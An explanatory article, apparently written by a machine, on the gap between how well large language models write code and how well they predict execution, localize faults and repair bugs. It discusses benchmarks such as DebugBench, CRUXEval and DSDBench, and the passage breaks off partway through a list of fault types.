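# The gap between writing code and debugging it in large language models

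## What is the gap between writing code and understanding it?

The generation-understanding gap is the difference between how often a large language model writes a correct program and how often it can trace, locate or repair faults in comparable programs. A large language model learns from a very large body of text and source code to predict what comes next in a text. When asked for a program, it writes a few characters at a time, each time continuing from the request and what it has already written. Many recent models write out some reasoning first. The program is not run during this process unless someone connects the model to other software. A model can therefore write working code without having to determine what the code does when it runs.

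Someone who writes a working program can usually explain what it does and, given time, why it broke. A language model's ability to write working code doesn't guarantee that it can do either, so these abilities have to be tested. The results depend heavily on the model, the year and the kind of bug.

### Basic terms

In the textbook chapter *Debugging*, Ko points out that "bug" can mean incorrect code, the program's misbehavior when that code runs, or the trouble this causes in the world. Here, a bug, or fault, is a mistake in the code. The root cause of a failure is the mistake that a programmer must correct to stop the failure.

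A program crashes when it reaches an instruction it cannot carry out and stops. Many bugs never cause a crash, and the program keeps running but gives a wrong answer. When a Python program crashes, it prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress with their line numbers. Oxford RSE's *Errors and exceptions*, a course page on programming, advises readers to skip to the bottom of the trace, which shows where the program stopped and the type of error.

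A unit test is a small automatic check that a piece of code gives the expected result on a given input. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that, when asked to fix a bug in a login system, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs tests to check the fix. An agent can run a program, while a model without tools has to predict the outcome, so fixing the same bug is quite a different task for each.

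### One program, four abilities

The short Python function below should return the name of the warmest day. It takes a list of temperatures and a list of day names. Python numbers list entries from 0.

```
1  def warmest_day(temps, names):
2      best = 0
3      day = None
4      for i in range(len(temps)):
5          if temps[i] > best:
6              best = temps[i]
7              day = i
8      return names[day]
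```

The function passes a unit test with temperatures of 3, 8 and 5 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The variable `best` starts at 0, rises to 3 and then to 8, `day` ends up as 1, and line 8 returns entry 1 of the names, which is Tuesday. But if the temperatures are −4, −1 and −6, none exceeds 0, so lines 6 and 7 never run and `day` still holds Python's empty value `None` after the loop. Line 8 then tries to use `None` as an index into the names, and the program crashes. The stack trace points to line 8, but the mistake is on line 2, where the programmer assumed that at least one day would be above zero.

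*Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes such failures as a chain. When defective code runs, it puts the program into a wrong state, which may spread until it shows as a failure or may disappear first. So, as Zeller warns, a program without failures may still have defects. In the warm week, for example, Monday's 3 overwrites the bad starting value and nobody notices.

Execution prediction means stating what a program will output, or what values its variables will hold, without running it. For the warm week, a correct prediction is "Tuesday" for the output, or the sequence 0, 3, 8 for the values of `best`. This requires reading the code closely but not knowing what the function is for.

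Fault localization means naming the line that holds the root cause, here line 2. One method Ko describes is to work backwards from the failure. Line 8 failed because of `day`. Only lines 3 and 7 set `day`, and line 7 never ran because the comparison on line 5 was always false. That comparison depends on `best`, which got its value on line 2. A model that answers "line 8" may only have copied the stack trace, so some researchers score the root-cause line and the crash line separately.

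To expose a hidden fault, the model receives the function and its one passing test, with no crash to start from. It has to find a valid input on which the function goes wrong and give the right answer for it. Here, the input is −4, −1 and −6, and the right answer is Tuesday. This requires knowing what the function is for and thinking of a case its programmer missed.

Repair means changing the program so that it works. Starting `day` at 0 on line 3 stops the crash, but the function then returns Monday instead of Tuesday for the freezing week. Starting `best` at the first temperature gives Tuesday for that week, but it breaks every week whose first day is the warmest, including weeks that worked before. Starting `best` at minus infinity is a correct repair. Zeller notes that, in general, a fix for one failure may not fix related ones.

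A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *CodeMind* (2024), a study of how models reason about code, reported that models may repair code through shortcuts, pattern-matching or leaked answers, without a robust grasp of how it runs. For example, a model could recognize that the function above is meant to find a maximum and write the textbook version from memory, without working out why the original crashed.

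### Understanding as something measurable

The gap is W − D, where W is the share of problems for which a model writes a correct program and D is the share of comparable debugging tasks it gets right. The gap can be negative. D can measure any of the four abilities, so there are several gaps, and a model can close one without closing another.

"Understanding" here is shorthand for success on tasks like these. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), for instance, explicitly treats output prediction as a proxy for understanding code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes studying a model's inputs and outputs from studying the computations that connect them. Output prediction is a measure of the first kind, so a score of 95% on tracing problems doesn't reveal how the model computed its answers. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*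 (2026) found that larger models reliably solve code-tracing problems, but left for future work how far they model the execution and how far they merely simulate the behavior of someone who does.

A score also cannot show whether a model understands in the philosophical sense, or whether it experiences anything. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write. One sceptical argument it presents compares a system that knows symbols only through other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. That argument would apply equally to a model with a perfect debugging record, so measuring the gap cannot show whether the argument is right.

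A test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same skills, such as analogical reasoning and judging grammar, in easier and harder formats. The harder formats lowered scores, most of all for small models with less training data. Similarly, a model may fail a localization test because it miscounts line numbers. A model can also pass a test by using a shallow rule of thumb, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that high accuracy alone does not establish the matching competence.

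### The Generative AI Paradox

The general idea that models might produce things they do not understand got its name and its first broad test from West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Their hypothesis compares models with people. Write g for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding on some task t. Then

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

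A person who generates as well as the model does will understand better than the model, by a margin ε large enough to matter.

In selective tests of understanding, the model had to pick the right response from a set of candidates, on tasks for which it could also write a response. In interrogative tests, it had to answer questions about its own output. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that the story mentions only one design.

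The selective tests covered 13 language datasets, including dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization and common sense. They compared the models' generated responses with the datasets' human-written reference responses, and the models' accuracy at choosing a response with that of crowd workers on the same questions. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the human standard at generating but fell short of it at choosing. Both models did so on 7. Accuracy at choosing depended heavily on how difficult the wrong options were. In one summarization task, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were off-topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

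None of these datasets involved code, and the result is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", suggests, because it compares models with people. A model can fit the hypothesis even if it scores higher at understanding than at generating, as long as people of equal generating skill score higher still at understanding. In the image experiments, models were more accurate at choosing than at generating. For the interrogative tests, West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people can answer simple questions about their own work. The paper gives a good reason to measure writing and debugging separately, but it is weak evidence about which of the two a single model will do better.

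Later work found similar gaps. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives a case in which GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then misjudges the same answer. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it under given constraints.

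Mancoridis and colleagues also explain why this should worry anyone who gives models tests designed for people. Such a test works because people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, which the questions can catch. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, it can pass the test and still have the concept wrong. Coding challenges are among the tests they list.

### What a fair comparison needs

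It is easy to produce a gap by accident. Suppose a model writes 90% of a set of beginners' exercises correctly, and a different study finds that it fixes 50% of the bugs in a set of long data-analysis scripts. That looks like a gap of 40 points. Now suppose someone fills in the two missing measurements (all the numbers are invented):

| | Writes the program | Fixes a bug in it |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners' exercises | 90% | 91% |
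| Data-analysis scripts | 48% | 50% |

The model is very slightly better at fixing code than at writing it on both kinds of problem. The 40-point gap came entirely from comparing an easy writing test with a hard debugging test.

Differences in task difficulty can also make models score lower at writing code than at understanding it. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), every model did worst at writing code, and most did best at repairing syntax. Several small models scored three or four letter grades lower at writing than at the other tasks. These results don't show that the models understand code better than they write it, because solving a course problem takes much more work than repairing a syntax mistake.

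Tests of writing and understanding code should use the same problems and the same model. The results also depend on who wrote the code. *ReMind* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 correctly predicted the execution of its own programs 85.5% of the time, but that of other models' programs only about 48 to 55% of the time. A study that tests each model on its own code will tend to find a smaller gap than one that gives every model the same code from another source.

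Guessing also makes scores for writing and understanding code hard to compare. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, showed models an equal mix of correct programs and plausible wrong ones and asked which were correct. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 got about 60% right and GPT-4 about 80%, while guessing would get 50%. Rescaling the scores with (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, gives about 0.2 and 0.6. A pass rate for writing programs needs almost no such correction, because guessing almost never produces a working program, so a raw 60% means very different things on the two tests.

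A model can "fix" a program by ignoring it and writing a new one, so a model that solves a problem 70% of the time from scratch should also succeed at about 70% of repairs without looking at the bug. In early 2024, Gu and colleagues compared repair with a fresh attempt at the same problem. They gave the models no test results and said only that the program was wrong. DeepSeek-Coder did better by repairing than by starting over on 35 of 81 problems from one dataset, and in the other settings repair did worse than starting over on a strong majority of problems.

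The last requirement is equal access to tests, tools, information and instructions. If the model can run its code while writing but not while debugging, the comparison measures the value of running code. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes the same problem in comparisons of models with people, where the people received context that the models did not, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

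### DebugBench, an early matched comparison

In *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) were among the first to compare debugging and writing code on the same problems at scale. They took solutions that users had posted on LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles, and had GPT-4 plant bugs in them. Filtering left 4,253 cases in C++, Java and Python. To reduce the risk that a model had been trained on the answers, they used only solutions dated after June 2022, later than the training data of the two commercial models they tested.

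The bugs fall into four groups. Syntax errors, such as a missing colon, break the grammar of the language. Reference errors use a name that does not exist or a wrong position in a list. A program with a logic error can run but computes the wrong thing. The fourth and largest group, with 2,218 cases, contains programs with two to four bugs. Three programmers inspected a sample of 180 cases and found that 92.1% met all the quality criteria, which included resembling real bugs.

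GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) did best of the six models, repairing 75.0% of cases, followed by GPT-3.5 with 62.1%. GPT-4's repair rate ranged from 93.6% on missing colons to 55.9% on programs with four bugs. Three experienced programmers fixed 193 of 216 bugs, twelve of each type, but part of their advantage came from being able to run the code in a development environment, which the models could not do.

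Tian and colleagues then had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write programs for the same puzzles. Fixing syntax and reference errors was generally easier than writing the program, but fixing logic errors or multiple bugs was as hard or harder. They conclude from the overall pattern that debugging is the easier task, which seems too generous to the models. Each faulty program was a correct solution that had been slightly damaged, so the model started with nearly the whole answer. If it was no better at fixing a logic error than at writing the program from scratch, the nearly complete solution helped it very little.

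They also asked whether a model tends to debug the puzzles it can solve. For this they used the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. Let a be the number of problems on which the model succeeds at both tasks, d the number on which it fails both, and b and c the numbers on which it succeeds only at writing or only at debugging. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

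The correlations ranged from 0.115 (GPT-4 on reference errors) to 0.353 (GPT-4 on logic errors), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. All were positive, so the two abilities are related, but the paper's abstract calls the correlation strong, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. From knowing that GPT-4 could write a program, you could predict only a little about whether it could fix it.

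The models behind these results are outdated, but the experimental design is still sound. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, applied a similar design to newer models and real mistakes, using 356 faulty submissions to the programming contest site Codeforces for which the same person later submitted a working version. Averaging their results over all 356 shows that GPT-5-nano solved about 90% of the problems from scratch and repaired about 76% of the submissions, while GPT-5.1 solved about 96% and repaired about 89%. The gap was smaller for the stronger model, though part of it may come from the instructions, because only the repair prompt required changing as few lines as possible. On the 115 submissions closest to the programmer's own fix, GPT-5.1 did slightly better at repair than at writing, 95% against 93%, a difference of two or three cases.

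## Can a model predict what a program will do when it runs?

To debug a program by reading it, you have to work out what the code actually does and compare that with what it should do. If you can't run the program, you need execution prediction. Take this loop:

```
1  n = 10
2  for x in [4, 6, 3, 5]:
3      if x > n:
4          n = n + x
5      else:
6          n = n - x
```

On each pass, the loop adds x to n if x is larger than n, and otherwise subtracts x from n. The last column of the table shows what happens if a reader makes one mistake and takes "6 > 6" to be true on the second pass.

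| Pass | x | n before | Is x > n? | n after | n after, with the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | no | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | no | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | yes | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | yes | 8 | 4 |

The reader makes no further mistake, but the wrong n also leads to the wrong branch on passes 3 and 4, so every later value is wrong. Now suppose line 3 contains a bug because the programmer meant to write "greater than or equal to" and expected the result 4. A reader who makes this slip traces the intended program instead of the written one, gets 4, and concludes that the code is fine.

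Small error rates compound over a long run. If a model gets each pass right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k passes right with probability p^k. At p = 0.99, that probability is 96% for 4 passes, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

### CRUXEval

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, the best-known test of execution prediction. They had Meta's Code Llama 34B write many Python functions that use common operations on text, lists and dictionaries, and ran each function to record its true output. They removed functions that were long, unpredictable or heavy on arithmetic, and picked 800 of the rest at random. Each has 3 to 13 lines, and they judged that a good programmer could work through one in about a minute. In output prediction, the model being tested gets a function and an input and has to state the output. In input prediction, it gets the function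 and an output and has to give an input, and any input that produces that output counts as correct.

One function takes the list 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 and adds four items to its end. It copies the item fourth from the end, then the third from the end, then the second from the end, then the last. Each copy lengthens the list and shifts these positions, so the added items are 6, 3, 6, 6. GPT-4 predicted 6, 1, 3, 1, which is what you'd get by copying the last four items of the original list, a more ordinary thing for a program to do.

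GPT-4 predicted 63% of outputs correctly when it had to answer directly, and no open model (one whose weights anyone can download) got more than 44%. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, its score rose to 81%, the best result at the time, while Code Llama 34B reached 46%.

Gu and colleagues also found early evidence that models can get better at writing code without getting better at tracing it. WizardCoder 34B is a version of Code Llama 34B further trained on material generated by OpenAI's models. This training raised the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder did not do significantly better than Code Llama on CRUXEval. Among models without this kind of training, scores on the two benchmarks tended to rise together.

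CRUXEval is now too easy for the best models. In *STEPWISE-CODEX-Bench*, Yan, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported scores ranging from 95.3% for Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not report output prediction and input prediction separately. In April 2026, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on output prediction.

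These scores depend on the test setup as well as the model. *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (Liu, 2026) tested models on 135 of the 800 functions. DeepSeek-R1 predicted 87% of outputs correctly, compared with the 97.6% reported by Yan and colleagues. The sample was small, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Text also seems to be harder to predict than numbers. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examined a model trained on records of running programs and found that text made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the model's wrong predictions.

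### Longer runs and the values along the way

Short functions no longer separate the best models, so researchers have moved to longer programs. Yan and colleagues combined about nine small functions into each program and asked how many basic operations it would carry out on a given input. The average in the hard set was 69. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, got 78.4% of these programs right, and GPT-4.1, which isn't trained that way, got 14.7%. To get a program right, a model had to be correct on every input, and there were nine inputs per program on average. If o3's errors were independent, its score would correspond to about 97% accuracy on each input.

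*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), published in October, asked about values in the middle of a run as well as final outputs. It uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to hard programming-contest problems, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one library routine. Each case has four questions:

- What does the program print for an input that gives a short run?
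- What does it print for an input that gives a longer run?
- In the longer run, what values do certain variables hold at a given point inside a loop?
- What values do the same variables hold just after the loop ends?

The models had no tools, so they could not run code. The researchers tested three of the four models with reasoning set to high and again with it off, or at the minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

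| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
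| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores are completion-aware, meaning a missing answer counts as wrong, so a model can't gain by failing to respond to hard questions. This rule made little difference here because only 49 of 11,200 requests got no response. Of these, 47 were to GPT-5.6 Sol on minimal reasoning, and counting them as wrong lowered its overall score from 25.2% to 24.5%.

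Reasoning made the largest difference, but even with reasoning, every model did worse on long runs and worse still on the variables. On the Python programs, answers from the four high-reasoning settings went from right to wrong 339 times when the same program got the longer input, and from wrong to right 26 times.

The low scores on variables matter for debugging, because someone tracing a bug needs to know the variables' values as the program runs. In one published case, the number the program prints is also one of the three values the model must give after the loop, so a model can get the output right and still be wrong about the other two. But part of the drop may come from the more complicated answer format.

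The models did much worse on library code. The researchers took one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, and gave it 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of the 120 questions right, and every other setting got none. One routine can't represent library code in general, but Liu found a similar drop with 135 problems from ten widely used Python projects. Four models from 2025, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted 28 to 34% of outputs correctly, compared with 87 to 92% on the CRUXEval sample. Liu attributes the drop to functions that depend on other functions, calls to outside libraries, and inputs that are complex objects instead of simple numbers or text.

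The October study warns against using its scores to infer an internal failure, such as the models simulating the program and losing track after too many steps. Besides adding steps, a longer input can change which branches the program takes, how large its numbers get and how long the answer is.

One of its analyses also fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation. If a model had the same chance p of getting each step right, its odds of a wrong answer after k steps would be p^(−k) − 1, so doubling the number of steps would at least double the odds. Across 8,721 answers about Python programs, doubling the number of steps multiplied the odds of an error by only about 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), after adjustment for the model, the type of question and the most data the program held at once. This analysis was exploratory, and the programs differ in many other ways, so it doesn't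 rule out step-by-step simulation. But it suggests that the number of steps is a poor predictor of which programs a model will get wrong.

### Simulation or recognition?

A model can reach a correct output without following every step. One program in the October study processes a string of 1,002 characters, alternating between 0 and 1, and adds a number to a running total on each pass. The first eight passes add 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6 and 2, which is enough to show the pattern. The odd passes add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, for a sum of 250,500, and the 501 even passes add 2 each, for a sum of 1,002. Adding the two sums gives the correct output, 251,502, without tracing the remaining 994 passes.

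This kind of shortcut is fine for debugging, because it comes from the code as written. Recognizing a familiar program and giving its usual result is much riskier, since a program with a bug often looks almost exactly like a correct one. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) notes that a correct output can also come from flawed reasoning. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a consistency score that penalizes a model for getting a later step right after getting an earlier one wrong. Another partial remedy is to change a familiar program so that its usual result is wrong.

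*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict a program's exit code, the number it returns when it stops to signal success or an error. Each model received a program in a small language, along with the language's complete written rules, and had to predict whether the program would run successfully or end in an error. If the program would end in an error, the model also had to name the rule responsible. In one variation, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, the rules replaced the usual symbols with unfamiliar ones, such as a star.

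The strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, got 98 to 99% right on short human-written programs under the normal rules, depending on the rules' notation. It got 88 to 98% with unfamiliar symbols, but only 71 to 77% with swapped meanings. It could apply written rules quite well when the symbols had no earlier meaning to conflict with them. Most of the other models did worse with unfamiliar symbols than with swapped meanings, so they seem to have relied more on what they already knew. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger models may do better.

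Some answers correctly predicted that a program would fail but cited the wrong rule. A test that checked only whether the model predicted the failure would have marked them correct. In one five-line program, a `continue` command, which skips to the next pass of a loop, appeared outside any loop. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B predicted an error but cited the rule for `break`, the command that leaves a loop. In another case, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly explained that the program took a remainder after division by zero but gave the number of a neighboring rule. That looks like a clerical slip, but it counted as a wrong answer. Across the normal and changed rules, the three strongest models cited the wrong rule in about 1 to 3% of their answers on the human-written programs. On machine-generated programs, typically hundreds of lines long, they did so in 10 to 17%.

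The names in a program can also mislead a model. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students on obfuscated code, which is code rewritten to be hard to read without changing what it does. Both groups predicted the outputs of the same 20 short functions. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 64% on the original code, 64% when the names were meaningless and 52% when they were misleading. The students' scores barely changed across the three versions, at 40%, 39% and 38%. When the order of execution was disguised instead, the model scored 57% and the students 34%.

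The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original code, 56% against 40%, and no model showed the same pattern. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely more on structure than on names. But the percentages are consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better that people and some models find the same tasks hard. The rank correlation between model and student accuracy, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four models trained to reason and 0.10 or less for the other three.

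The best evidence about stronger models comes from *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, in which Spiess, Devanbu and Barr altered CRUXEval. They gave 684 of its functions ten new inputs each. Separately, they replaced variable names with common but irrelevant ones, and tried new instructions that told the model to watch for errors and data types. The table shows the percentage of outputs each model predicted correctly.

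| Model | Original test | New inputs | Renamed variables | New instructions, original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 93.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 look equally good on the original test, but Gemini 3 Pro got all ten new inputs right for 97% of the functions and GPT-5.2 for only 56%. Gemini 3 Pro can't have remembered published answers for the new inputs, so it must have worked the outputs out in some way. GPT-5.2's test score also fell to between 76 and 80% whenever the researchers changed anything, even just the instructions. Most likely, GPT-5.2 had seen the test during training and recognized many of the questions in their original form. But the researchers did not check this, and they ran the models on their default settings, which may have allowed them different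 amounts of reasoning.

Some of the new inputs made the functions crash. The original instructions ask for an output and don't mention errors. With those instructions, GPT-5.2 predicted the correct error in only 15% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. When the researchers added a sentence about errors and an example of one, the scores rose to 81%, 98% and 88%. The models could usually predict the error, but often didn't unless the instructions mentioned that one was possible.

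## Can a model trace an error to the line that caused it?

In March 2025, the best models named the faulty line in fewer than half of a set of data science programs with one bug each. In October 2026, three newer models named the faulty line in nearly all of a set of short puzzle solutions. Models got much better at locating faults in those 19 months, but the later test was easier in several ways, so part of the difference between the two scores comes from the easier test.

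### DSDBench

*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSDBench, a set of 1,117 faulty Python programs that load, clean, and analyze or plot data. The programs average 65 lines, and 741 of them contain one bug while the other 376 contain two to nine.

Yang and colleagues started from working solutions to tasks in three existing benchmarks. They gave GPT-4o a solution and a description of its data file, and told it to change lines that call data science libraries so that the program still looked plausible but crashed. This produced small mistakes in otherwise good code. They also had a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempt the tasks from scratch, and kept the attempts that crashed. These contained beginners' mistakes such as missing imports. For the multi-bug programs, they combined bugs already recorded for the same task.

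They ran the single-bug programs under snoop, a tool that logs a Python program's execution. They used the logs to record the cause line (which contains the root cause), the effect line (where the program crashes) and the error message. In the warmest-day function, the cause line is line 2 and the effect line is line 8. An error whose cause and effect lines differ is a multi-hop error, and 356 of the 741 single-bug programs have one. The team then checked the annotations in two rounds, with pass rates of 83% and 87%, and corrected the mistakes they found.

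One of the programs has to predict employment in March 2020 from employment in March 2019. It keeps the 2019 figures in `X` and the 2020 figures in `y`. Some of the 2020 figures are missing, so the correct program fills the gaps with the average and stores the result in `y`. In the faulty version, the line that should do this is `X = imputer.fit_transform(y)`, which overwrites the 2019 figures and leaves the gaps in `y`. The program runs for two more steps and then crashes at `model.fit(X_train, y_train)`, because the fitting function doesn't accept missing values.

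The models received the faulty program and were told whether to look for one bug or several, but they couldn't run the program and didn't get a stack trace. They had to return the cause line, the effect line and the error message. A line counted as correct only if it matched the recorded line exactly, while GPT-4o graded the error messages for meaning rather than exact wording. On a multi-bug program, an answer counted only if it was right for every bug. The table gives the percentage of programs each model got right.

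| Model | One bug: cause line | One bug: effect line | One bug: message | Several bugs: cause lines | Several bugs: effect lines | Several bugs: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 15.1 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7 | 35.2 | 34.0 | 12.3 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6 | 36.2 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.3 | 10.4 | 4.7 |
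| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 14.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The strict scoring could produce most of the large drop on multi-bug programs. If GPT-4o had a 39% chance of finding each bug, independently of the others, it would find both bugs in 15% of two-bug programs and all three in 6% of three-bug programs. It scored 20.3% on programs with 2.87 bugs on average. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives 23% and 11%, and its actual score of 15.1% lies between them. The calculation ignores how bugs in the same program can interfere with each other.

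Yang and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length. Some of these models' online services were unreliable, so they compared models on a random subset of only 96 single-bug and 40 multi-bug programs. On the single-bug programs, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 named 47 cause lines and DeepSeek-V3 named 43. The difference was much larger for effect lines, which R1 named 47 times and V3 named 27 times. This fits the evidence that reasoning helps a great deal with execution prediction, since naming the effect line requires working out how far the program gets before it crashes.

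OpenAI's o1-mini named every cause line in 14 of the 40 multi-bug programs, DeepSeek-R1 in 13 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 8. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each did so in 5. The 95% confidence interval is about 22 to 50% for o1-mini and about 5 to 26% for GPT-4o. Reasoning probably helped the first three models, but the subset is too small to show by how much.

The conference version of the paper, from November 2025, adds tests of prompting methods and coding agents but no models newer than DeepSeek-R1. One method asks the model the same question several times and takes its most common answer. This raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy at finding the line that caused the error from 26.0% to 40.6% on the 96 programs. But GPT-4o gained only two percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3 lost two.

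### What cause-line and effect-line scores measure

The models in DSDBench had to predict the effect line and the error message, which someone fixing a crash would normally get from the stack trace. Effect-line accuracy therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts execution. Cause-line accuracy measures something closer to proofreading, because the model looks for a mistake that is known to exist but has no symptom to work back from. A model might do much better if given the stack trace, but the main DSDBench scores don't cover that case.

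All ten models in the full test correctly identified cause lines more often than effect lines. For three of them, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, Yang and colleagues compared multi-hop errors, where the cause and effect are on different lines, with errors where they are on the same line. The models found the cause about equally well in both cases, but they were much worse at identifying the effect line of a multi-hop error. If they had found the cause by working out where the program crashes and tracing backwards, trouble with the effect line should have made the cause harder to find too. More likely, they first picked out a line that looked wrong and then predicted its effect.

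The published reasoning for the employment program is consistent with this. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 both picked out the faulty line quickly but struggled to explain why Python would crash. Gemini's explanation was that the data might contain text such as "N/A", which would make the program crash on the faulty line itself. DeepSeek-R1's explanation, that some of the numbers were missing, was correct.

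Neither model had seen the data, though. If the 2020 figures had been complete, the faulty program would have run without crashing and used the employment figure for March 2020 to predict that same figure. GPT-4o had a description and a sample of the data file when it planted bugs, but the prompts for the tested models mention only the task and the code, so part of the test was guessing what the data looked like.

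GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 traced errors more accurately when the cause was visible in the code. This is usually true of a NameError, which Python reports when a program uses a name that doesn't exist. For these errors, 64 to 85% of the cause lines the models named were right. The figure was 23 to 38% for KeyErrors, which often mean that the program tried to read a column that isn't in the data, and 0 to 13% for missing files. Missing keys and missing files account for 203 of the 741 single-bug programs. *CRANE-LLM* (2026), a study of crashes in machine learning notebooks, also notes that many crashes come from a mismatch between what the code assumes and the actual state of the program, such as the dimensions of the data. A programmer would settle such questions by looking at the data, so these failures are weak evidence of whether a model understands the code.

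Exact matching may also reject some reasonable answers. In a small trial on the single-bug subset, Yang and colleagues gave the coding agent Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt to fix each program by changing one line. The agent got 48.9% of the programs to run, compared with the 34.0% cause-line accuracy they report for the same model without an agent. They take this as a sign that models are better at writing a fix than at diagnosing a fault. But a programmer can often prevent a crash in more than one place, and DSDBench accepts only one cause line. With no limit on edits or attempts, the agent got nearly all the programs to run, often by rewriting large parts of them.

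Even unreliable diagnoses seem to be useful. On a set of hard data analysis tasks, GPT-4o solved 29.6% on its first attempt and 37.0% after revising its programs using its own diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.1% to 38.7% and Qwen2.5-72B from 20.4% to 28.6%. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. But when the diagnosis left out the effect line, Qwen2.5-72B did worse than on its first attempt, so the content of the diagnosis mattered too.

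### Rewriting the code around a fault

If models find faults mainly because a line looks wrong, they should locate faults less accurately after a behavior-preserving transformation, which changes how the surrounding code looks without changing what the program does. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, using ten models and 750,013 localization tasks.

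They started with 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each with a description of what it should do. They left out programs under 50 lines, and the average program they tested had 250. Into each they planted simple one-line faults of four types:

- a loop that runs one time too many or too few
- a return statement in the wrong place, which ends a function early
- an "and" in place of an "or", or the reverse
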